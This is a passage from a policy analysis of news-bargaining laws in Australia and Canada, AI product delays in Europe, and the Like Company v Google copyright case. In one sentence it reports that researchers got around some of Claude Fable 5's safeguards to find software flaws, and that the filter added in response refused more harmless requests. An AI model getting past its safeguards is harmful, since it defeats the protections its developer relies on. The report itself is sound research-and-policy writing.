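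Publishers welcomed the levy. Country Press Australia, which represents around 240 local and regional titles, told AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) that the best result would be commercial agreements rather than collecting a charge. The White House had called the draft "foreign extortion", and CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, called it "discriminatory". The levy falls on three American companies and TikTok, so Washington had an interest in opposing it. UTS suspects that trade considerations helped persuade Australia to keep the levy linked to bargaining rather than simply tax the platforms.

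### Canada's Online News Act

Canada passed the Online News Act in June 2023. Like the Australian code, it relied on bargaining backed by final-offer arbitration, and it covered links as well as extracts. But it applied to any platform that met its criteria for size and bargaining power, so a minister could not keep a company out by declining to designate it, as the Australian treasurer could. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, could exempt a company that showed it was already contributing fairly to Canadian news.

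Meta began removing news in Canada on 1 August 2023, before the duty to bargain took effect. Canadians can no longer see or share posts from Canadian or foreign news outlets on Facebook or Instagram. Meta argued that publishers post their own articles because they want readers, and that Facebook had sent them 1.9 billion clicks in a year, which it valued at C$230 million. The Canadian government responded by suspending its advertising on Meta's platforms. Publishers and broadcasters asked the Competition Bureau to stop the block, arguing that Meta was abusing a dominant position. French publishers had won an order against Google with a similar argument, but the block in Canada continued.

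Google also said it would remove links to Canadian news when the law took effect that December, and objected that its liability would have no limit. In September the government estimated that under its draft rules Google might owe C$172 million a year and Meta C$62 million. On 29 November the government settled with Google for C$100 million a year, rising with inflation.

Google pays a single organisation, now the Canadian Journalism Collective, which divides the money among news outlets. In return, Google is exempt from arbitration and from bargaining with each outlet. The arrangement lasts five years and expires in 2029, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on a blog critical of Meta. The settlement capped Google's cost at 42% below the government's estimate. Publishers received more than Google was first willing to pay, and they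 kept their search traffic after losing traffic from Facebook.

### What Meta's block did

The most detailed research comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. Its researchers compared activity on Canadian outlets' social media accounts before and after the block, and surveyed Canadians about where they found news. A year after the block began, they reported that:

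- outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, meaning likes, comments, shares and similar reactions;
- their engagement across all social media had fallen by 43%;
- about 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media;
- Canadians were seeing news on Facebook and Instagram about 11 million fewer times a day;
- only 22% of Canadians knew that the block existed.

The first figure is unsurprising, because a block on news outlets would remove most of their engagement. The 43% fall is more informative. If engagement on other platforms had stayed the same, Facebook and Instagram must have provided about half of the total before the block (85% of 50% is about 43%). Outlets therefore did not make up the loss by posting on TikTok or YouTube, at least in the first year.

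However, the study measured engagement, not visits to news sites or advertising revenue. It also had no foreign comparison group like the one Calzada and Gil used for Spain. Some of the fall in engagement may have happened anyway, since Facebook was already showing people less news in other countries. That trend does not as easily explain why so many local outlets stopped posting.

Users found substitutes more easily than publishers did. In an earlier study, the same group looked at about 1,000 publishers' pages and several hundred political groups and commentators. Engagement with the political groups held up after the block, as images and memes replaced news links. People also shared screenshots of articles, which the block did not catch. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that the share of engagement going to sources it considered unreliable rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the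 block to 6.9% in the 90 days after. Part of that rise occurred because removing reliable outlets increases the share of everything that remains.

Meta appears to have lost very little. SimilarWeb's figures showed almost no change in Facebook's daily users in Canada, or in the time they spent on the site, during the first month of the block. One month is a short period, but Meta has kept the block in place for more than three years, which it probably would not have done if the block were driving users away.

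### Why Google paid and Meta did not

For a company that can drop news and keep the rest of its service, the relevant part of B is only what news adds to that service. Call this N. Dropping news is better than paying when

C + P > N + L

In Canada L was zero for both companies, because the Act gave publishers no claim on a platform that carried no news.

Facebook's N was close to zero because people open Facebook to see posts from friends, groups and pages, and when news disappears, the feed shows other content. A user who wanted a particular article might notice, but most Canadians never knew that news had gone. Even a payment well below C$62 million was therefore too much for Meta, which also had to consider other governments.

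A search engine without news would often give poor answers to searches about a wildfire or an election result. Users might then try Bing, and perhaps stay there for searches that carry advertising. This makes N larger for Google, though Google has published evidence that N is still small. In late 2024 and early 2025, it removed European publishers' news from search results for 1% of users in eight EU countries, including Spain. It reported that usage fell by 0.8% and that advertising revenue did not measurably change.

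Google designed that test and had a financial interest in the result. The test could not measure what would happen if everyone knew that Google had no news, or if a rival advertised the fact. But it suggests that Google's threat in Canada was more credible than its threat to leave Australia, because Google would have lost some usage by removing news but all its earnings in the country by closing its search engine. The discount and the fixed price look like what a government offers a company that really might drop news.

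Size also helps explain the difference. Google handles most searches in Canada, so removing news there would have prompted action from competition authorities, as it had in France. Meta took a similar risk but had less to lose.

Publishers and governments describe Meta's block as an attempt to punish Canada and frighten other countries, while the companies describe it as a refusal to buy something they did not need. Both accounts can be true. If Meta hoped to discourage other legislators, Australia's reaction suggests that it gained little. Australian ministers saw from Canada that a platform would drop news, and they responded with the levy.

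### The block in late 2026

Meta was still blocking news in early November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). Later that month, Politico reported that the company and the government had been close to a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's summary of the report, *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), in exchange for an exemption from the Act, Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and funded two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective. Politico's report relied on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it.

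On those terms Meta would pay nothing for links. MediaPolicy.ca expects the commercial deals to be licences for news used in Meta's AI products, like those Meta already has with Reuters, News Corp and Le Monde. The blog complains that Meta would be offering contracts it wanted anyway and would choose which outlets received them. Meta is probably willing to pay for AI licences because an assistant needs a source to answer questions about current events, whereas a feed can show other posts in place of news.

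Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter the media workers' union sent to Miller on 2 December, opposes any deal that brings in less than Google's C$100 million a year. That is C$38 million more than the government once estimated Meta would owe, and Meta has shown that it can do without Canadian news. The union's better argument is that 142 local outlets have closed in five years. This is a reason to find money for local news, but it does not make Meta more likely to provide it.

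Canada has begun to turn to public money to support journalism. The 2026 federal budget expanded a tax credit for journalists' wages and increased support for local reporting. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, concludes in a critical post, *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, that the government has largely abandoned its strategy of making platforms pay. That is slightly overstated, because Google is still paying. Legree (2026), in *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*, reported that in August the publishers' association News Media Canada saw "zero evidence" that the government was moving away from the Act.

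Meta could also owe payment under the Act, despite its news block, if the CRTC rules that it still makes news available. MediaPolicy.ca reports that Meta lets some minor Canadian outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day, and that a legal challenge had been before the CRTC for 290 days by 21 November. Meta could avoid payment by removing the remaining stories as well.

Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told Politico that trade talks with the United States would "very likely" settle the matter and that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, sees this as a pressure tactic and notes that Canada had already rescinded its digital services tax the year before. Google had no comparable help in Spain in 2014. An American company that can get its government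 to raise a foreign law in trade talks may be able to change the law without leaving the market, or it may drop the content and wait, as Meta has.

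## AI products delayed or withheld in Europe, 2018 to 2026

Meta has kept news off its Canadian services for more than three years. AI developers have also kept products out of Europe, but usually for weeks or months, and rarely to avoid a payment. Data protection law caused most of the delays, which tended to end once the company changed the product or regulators explained what they would accept.

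### How often Europe waits

The best count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. GovAI collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It identified the models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

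| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the most capable model | 71 days, for the web app only | none |

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. The total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to about 67. GovAI attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three have no stated main cause.

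The main regulatory barrier was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, especially when a company had trained a model on such data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models did.

GovAI calls its judgements about the causes of delays tentative. A company would rather blame a regulator than admit that its product isn't ready, and researchers who rely on public statements may repeat the excuse. CEPA, an American think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected companies of delaying launches on purpose to undermine the new rules. Delays became less common, however, even though the EU added two large technology laws during these years and companies had more to protest about in 2026 than in 2022. This counts against deliberate delay as a general explanation. GovAI found no model publicly released in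 the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or the UK late.

GovAI suggests that the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The UK kept the GDPR nearly unchanged after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. This supports the point about clarity, but the gap is only about 15 releases in eight years, and language support could account for a few of them.

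The 11% figure also weights a minor research model the same as a flagship. GovAI therefore checked how long Europeans waited for whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. EU users waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and British users never waited.

### What the count leaves out

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, had delayed any release. But the act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, so the study covers just ten months of them. The EU could not enforce those rules until August 2026, after the study period ended. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. A developer that ignored a duty before it could be fined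 might behave differently afterwards.

The study covers models from four companies, so it omits Apple and most of the features that companies build on top of models. One such feature is AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above search results. When Google introduced them in the United States in May 2024, European users still saw only a list of links. That delay affected far more people than the late release of a specialist model would have.

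Records of delays also show little of what companies gave up to avoid them. If a developer removes a feature to launch on time and never mentions it again, the record shows only a punctual launch. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes one of the GovAI researchers, John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider delays when they design and apply AI rules. Policymakers would also need to know about features that companies never offered in Europe.

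### Italy blocks ChatGPT

In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no clear legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

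In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the block began, having made several changes:

- It explained more fully which personal data it used for training.
- It gave people in Europe a form for objecting to that use.
- It let users turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training.
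- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

The changes the Garante requested were cheap, and OpenAI could make them in a month. It did not have to retrain its model or pay for its training data, and it could offer the same forms and notices in every other EU country.

Italian revenue alone gave OpenAI little reason to settle with the Garante. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI said it would appeal and called the fine nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of roughly €0.8 million. But leaving Italy would have achieved little, because the GDPR applied across the EU and authorities in several other member states were already looking into ChatGPT. Google had reason to leave Spain to avoid setting a precedent, whereas OpenAI could use a settlement with the Garante as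 a model for dealing with the other authorities.

A company with less to lose in Europe may not try to satisfy regulators there. In early 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek after the company told it that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The French and Spanish authorities opened investigations instead, according to *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025). Arnal counts 46 data protection authorities that could each interpret the GDPR differently: 27 national ones in the EU, 16 in the German states, and those of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

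### Sam Altman's threat to leave

On 24 May 2023, less than a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He was worried that the act would class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later, after European politicians had criticised him, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

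Altman spoke before the European Parliament had voted on its version of the act, so he still had something to gain by sounding worried. The final act imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed and opened an office in Dublin, so it was willing to accept some regulation of its models. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have accepted the draft Altman was complaining about, because legislators changed the text before they passed it. His remark was also conditional, and OpenAI may have found that it could comply.

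### Claude arrives ten months late

Anthropic never threatened to leave the EU, but it took longer to launch there. It opened the website of its chatbot, Claude, to American and British users in July 2023, and by that autumn people in 95 countries could use it, none of them in the EU. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 and opened the website to EU users on 14 May, which is the 71-day delay GovAI reported.

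European software developers could use Claude 3 Opus from the first day through its API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. The obstacle was therefore probably running a consumer service, not offering the model itself. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is directly responsible for the personal data its users type in, but a business that builds its own product through the API takes on much of that responsibility. Anthropic was then a young company with a small staff, which fits GovAI's view that delays fell as developers built up their legal departments.

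Ten weeks is a long time for an AI product. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, the day before Claude became available in the EU.

### Meta and the Llama models

Meta has the highest rate of delays in GovAI's data, and its dispute over training data helps explain why. In May 2024 it told users that it would train its Llama models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, going back to 2007. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data with the person's consent, or without it if the company has a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override. Meta relied on legitimate interest and offered users a form to object. According to CEPA, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications.

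On 6 June the Austrian privacy group NOYB filed complaints with 11 national authorities. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. Meta also paused it in the UK, so the EU and the UK started from the same position with nearly the same law.

In the UK, Meta made its objection form simpler and gave people longer to use it, and on 13 September it announced that it would go ahead. The Irish regulator instead referred the general questions to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate. The board published its opinion on 17 December. It set out three steps for judging whether a company can rely on legitimate interest:

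1. Identify the interest the company is pursuing.
2. Check that it needs to process the data for that purpose.
3. Weigh the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned.

The board left each national authority to apply the test to individual models. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume its plan in the EU. It began training on Europeans' posts at the end of May, more than eleven months after pausing the plan, compared with a pause of three months in the UK.

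Arnal concludes that the EU's problem is how it applies the GDPR, not the GDPR itself. The comparison supports her on speed, but the British regulator did not formally approve Meta's plan. It told Meta it would have to show continuing compliance, which left the company with some legal risk. Part of the difference may be that Meta felt safer taking that risk with one British regulator than with dozens of European ones.

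In July 2024, while the EU pause was in force, Meta decided not to release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU. These models could interpret images as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The withdrawal was partial, because Meta kept releasing text-only Llama models in the EU.

Meta put the exclusion into the Llama 3.2 licence that September. People living in the EU and companies based there received no rights to the multimodal models, although Europeans could still use products that other companies built with them. Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because all the Llama 4 models were multimodal, EU companies had no licence for any of them.

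Llama was free to download elsewhere, so Meta gave up little direct revenue by withholding it in Europe. A fine for breaching the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, or about $5.4 billion on Meta's 2023 revenue. Even a small chance of such a fine could outweigh the benefit of giving the model to European developers. The exclusion also helped Meta's lobbying. In September 2024, Meta drafted an open letter warning that Europeans would miss out on new technology unless the rules became clearer. More than 50 companies signed it, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify.

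Meta took a different approach with products that kept people on its own apps. It launched its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, at first with text chat only, and stayed in the market after refusing to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its latest delay was shorter, at 90 days. Muse, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as booking a trip, reached the EU on 7 December 2026, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). It had been available to American users since 8 September, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026).

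### Apple withholds Siri AI

The most prominent new case of 2026 involves Apple, which GovAI did not study, and concerns competition rather than personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to let rival services work with their systems. If a phone has a built-in assistant, its maker may have to give competing assistants similar access to the phone's functions and contents. Apple argues that such access puts its users' privacy and security at risk.

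Apple first delayed its AI features in the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty over the DMA. It later released them on Macs and, in April 2025, on iPhones and iPads. In June 2026 it announced that Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that regulators had rejected all its proposed solutions over several months. The EU blamed Apple in turn, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no release date this time. At the end of June, Apple's Tim Cook held talks with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The talks were reportedly "constructive", according to Mendes (2026) in *Tim Cook and EU tech chief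 hold virtual meeting over Siri AI*.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to EU users on its Mac computers and Vision Pro headset. The EU has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA's strictest rules, but not those of the Mac or the headset, so Apple withheld the feature only where the duty applied. This makes it less likely that Apple was protesting against Europe in general, though it may still have hoped that disappointed iPhone owners would pressure the EU.

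Apple's position resembles Meta's in Canada. Meta could drop news and keep Facebook, and Apple can leave out Siri AI and keep selling iPhones, so each company risks only what the missing feature adds. Apple also has a reason not to open its assistant to rivals in the EU, because regulators elsewhere might then ask for the same. Better guidance may not end this dispute, because Apple seems to understand what the regulators want and objects to it.

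Some European officials consider delays an acceptable tradeoff. Vera Jourová, the commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that new technology could arrive a month or two late, or even half a year, if that ensured it was good for people. Several delays were longer. Claude's website reached the EU ten months late, Meta's training pause lasted more than eleven months, and Europeans never received a licence for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4.

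### Washington cuts off access

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of an order from the American government. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

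Anthropic shut out everyone, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality. Its older models stayed online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

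The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

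Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days, about a quarter of the delay for Claude 3 Opus. The interruption was otherwise more disruptive because it removed a model people were already using and closed the API as well as the website. Neither guidance from European governments nor changes to Anthropic's European product could end it.

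Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly outside the United States. The US government approved restoring access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access only in September, three months after the first selected partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

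GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. One 18-day interruption is weak evidence for that, but another order could affect Europeans more. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners. It would then lose less revenue and have less reason to fight the order.

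### Waiting for guidance and refusing to pay

A developer that is unsure whether a product is legal can launch and risk a penalty, or wait until the rules are clearer. Suppose the product would earn b a month in the EU, and guidance that removes the risk will take m months to arrive. If the developer launches now, there is a chance q that it will owe a penalty F. Waiting is better when

q × F > m × b

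Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a penalty (q) is 10%, the penalty (F) is €500 million and the delay (m) is 12 months. The expected penalty is then €50 million. A developer should delay a free model that brings it €2 million a month in indirect benefits, since waiting would cost €24 million. It should launch a paid assistant that earns €75 million a month, since waiting would cost €900 million. The rule leaves out the harm a scandal might do, but it helps explain why Meta held back a free model for so long while delays of major paid products became rare.

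Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a frontier model earns good margins only for a few months, until competitors catch up. He was criticising American restrictions, but a delayed launch in Europe also misses those months. He adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide. If he is right, a developer has strong reasons to launch on time in a market as large as the EU.

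Google News stayed closed in Spain until the country replaced its law. Waiting for guidance would not have helped Google, because no regulator could have reduced the fee to zero. In the data protection disputes, OpenAI returned to Italy and Meta resumed its training without any change to the GDPR. An objection form or a clearer notice was enough, or nearly enough, but similar changes to Google News would not have removed the duty to pay. Apple's dispute over Siri AI is closer to the Spanish one, since Apple objects to the duty itself.

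The European delays therefore give little direct evidence about how AI developers would respond to a duty to pay for content. One of the few possible examples is AI Overviews in France. Google brought the summaries to Germany, Italy, Spain and several other EU countries in March 2025, but French users did not get them until summer 2026. Data protection law does not easily explain the difference, since the GDPR applies in all of these countries. But France's competition authority had already fined Google partly over Bard, so Google had good reason to expect another dispute there. Google eventually launched the summaries in France without settling the question of payment, and the French newspapers' complaint followed.

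## News in chatbot answers: Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide whether an AI summary of a news article needs the publisher's permission. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought the first case about generative AI to reach the court. It is the closest successor to the dispute over snippets because the publisher relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the EU's copyright directive, and the defendant is again Google.

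On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court, proposed an answer. An advocate general is an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow it. Szpunar would let chatbots repeat the facts in an article but not retell it so closely that the reader no longer needs the original, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges have not announced a date for their ruling. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

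### The article and Gemini's summary

Like Company runs several websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article in Hungarian and named the website in the request.

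Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. Its answer also included the claim that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, none of this was in the article. The invented figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

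Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles by Bard and its successor, Gemini, between June 2023 and May 2024. It claims only the press publishers' right, not copyright in the articles. It argues that the chatbots' answers go beyond the very short extracts that anyone may use, and that they replace visits to its website. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google replies that Gemini stores no copies of articles and generates new text from statistical patterns, so any similarity is incidental. That reasonably describes how a language model writes, but it does not help Google's defence much if the chatbot fetched the article just before answering.

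The Hungarian court sent four questions to Luxembourg in April 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes a dispute about answers that are "partially identical" to a publisher's web page. In simplified form, the Hungarian court asked:

1. Does a chatbot that gives such an answer make the article available to the public?
2. Does a company reproduce press articles when it trains a language model on them?
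3. If so, does the text and data mining exception allow this?
4. Does the chatbot's answer reproduce the article, and is the provider responsible?

### Where retrieval makes copies

A language model learns nothing new after its training ends, so a chatbot has to look up recent news. A typical system does this in six steps:

1. It turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. It looks these up in a search index and picks the pages that seem most relevant.
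3. It fetches the text of those pages from the publishers' websites, or from copies that a crawler made earlier. Either way, the system now holds a copy of the article.
4. It places passages from the article in the model's input, beside the user's question. This makes another copy, usually a temporary one.
5. The model writes an answer, drawing on both the passages and its training. The answer is itself a copy only if it takes enough of the article's expression.
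6. The system shows the answer to the user, often with links to the pages it used.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats retrieval as an "online use" of a press publication, which brings it within Article 15. Szpunar also presumes that Gemini used Like Company's articles in this way. The dolphin answer leaves some room for doubt, because Gemini would have been less likely to invent a pool if it had the article in its input.

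### When an answer infringes

Article 15 protects the publisher's investment in producing an article and does not give it a monopoly on the news. Szpunar concludes that the right covers the way an article tells its story, but not the facts it reports. In his view, a chatbot infringes the publisher's reproduction right in either of two situations:

- It gained access to the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall or a technical barrier against automated copying. The copies made during retrieval can then infringe even if the answer contains only facts.
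- Its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original.

A chatbot may therefore report that Kozsó has wanted dolphins at Lake Balaton for more than 20 years, but it may not retell the whole article in the same order and in nearly the same words. Changing some words is not a complete defence, because a paraphrase can still be recognisable.

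If the chatbot accessed an article lawfully, the publisher has to show both that its expression is recognisable in the answer and that the answer replaces the original. The publisher can therefore lose a visit to an answer that gives every fact in new words, without any infringement. This is a serious limit for publishers, whose main complaint is the loss of visits. Taken literally, the test might even be more lenient towards chatbots than the rules for aggregators are towards aggregators. An aggregator needs permission for anything longer than a very short extract, even if the extract makes readers want to click, whereas a chatbot could perhaps repeat a similar passage without permission as long as readers still had a reason to open the article. The judges may want to address that difference.

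Szpunar applies a stricter test to the right to make an article available to the public. A chatbot generally infringes that right only if the article's expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to questions on the subject, so a single answer in which it is recognisable would not normally be enough.

Although one could argue that users are responsible for any copying in the answers they request, Szpunar holds the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter the copying credibly and effectively. He does not list these measures, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing each answer with the original.

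Google also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. Spain's competition authority made much the same argument about aggregators in 2014. Szpunar rejects it because Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may hurt its position in search results. A publisher's decision not to block them is therefore weak evidence that it consents to Gemini using its articles.

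Like Company may still lose. Szpunar thinks its dolphin example probably does not meet his test, although the Hungarian court would have to decide that. The article had no paywall. Gemini's answer was also full of invented details, which may have helped Google because they make the answer hard to describe as a close retelling.

### Training inside and outside the EU

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. Nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an online use of a press publication. He still discusses training at length, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional.

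His view is that the text and data mining exception generally covers training. Like Company had argued that the exception did not apply because the training harmed it economically and was not scientific research. The research argument is weak, since the exception has no such requirement. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar sets two conditions for using the exception:

- The developer must have lawful access to the works. It may not collect them from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or break technical protections.
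- It must respect opt-outs in machine-readable form. A robots.txt file can serve as one, and so can Google-Extended, the control Google introduced in 2023. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use might count, if current crawlers can interpret it reliably.

Szpunar refers rightholders who want to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers of large models to publish. A summary can be accurate without showing whether the developer copied a particular article, so it may not help a small website much.

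The argument about economic harm is harder to dismiss. Under the three-step test in international copyright law, an exception must be limited to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder. Szpunar finds that training passes this test. Yet, as the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar also accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. A publisher could reply that selling such licences has become a normal way to exploit its articles.

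Szpunar separately examines whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes the usual starting point, which is that a country's copyright law governs copying done there. The AI Act complicates this because it covers any model offered to users in the EU and is meant to reach training abroad. In an interview for MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), Quintais said that copyright law does not require a developer training abroad to follow EU opt-outs. MLex adds that, in practice, the AI Act still makes respect for copyright a condition of market entry. If the judges follow Szpunar and decline to answer the training questions, they will probably leave this conflict unresolved.

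EU copyright law is harder for a developer to avoid in retrieval than in training. Szpunar concludes that Article 15 can govern Gemini's answers without breaching the principle that copyright is territorial. A company can train its model in California without copying anything in Hungary, but it still has to deliver its answers to the readers in Hungary who ask for them.

### Can publishers refuse?

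Szpunar believes that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Publishers could sell access to their articles because they could block chatbots from using them and sue over answers that copy too much.

Schrepel disputes this. He counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. He also notes that Szpunar cites no competition authority, although five have examined dealings between publishers and AI companies or Google since 2020. He accepts that unsourced statements can be true and considers several of these standard. His main objection is that bargaining power depends on what each side can do if talks fail. A publisher that blocks Google's crawlers may lose search traffic, whereas Google can base its answer on another newspaper's article.

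A chatbot provider needs the press, as Szpunar says, but would lose little if a single newspaper withdrew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider earns €100 million a year from answering questions about the news, and 50 newspapers cover mostly the same stories. If any one newspaper withdraws, the answers get slightly worse and earnings fall by €200,000. The provider will then pay that newspaper at most €200,000, so all 50 negotiating separately will get at most €10 million in total. If all 50 withdrew together, the provider would lose the full €100 million.

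The example fits general news best. A newspaper with exclusive reporting or a specialist archive is harder to replace, although others may repeat the facts once it has published them. Schrepel's point about search also applies mainly to Google. If a chatbot company has no search engine, a publisher can block its crawler without losing search visits, so the publisher can more easily refuse to deal with it.

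OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new standard robots.txt signal against AI training, but Cornelißen notes that the signal does not cover retrieval. A publisher could use it to keep articles out of future models and still have them appear in chatbot answers.

Competition law may do more. The European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct by Google about eleven months before the opinion, according to Schrepel, who criticises Szpunar for not mentioning it. France's competition authority had already objected to the way Google tied Bard to search. If the Commission found an abuse of a dominant position, it could order Google to let publishers keep their articles out of AI answers without losing their place in search. Such an order would not stop Google from getting the same facts from another newspaper.

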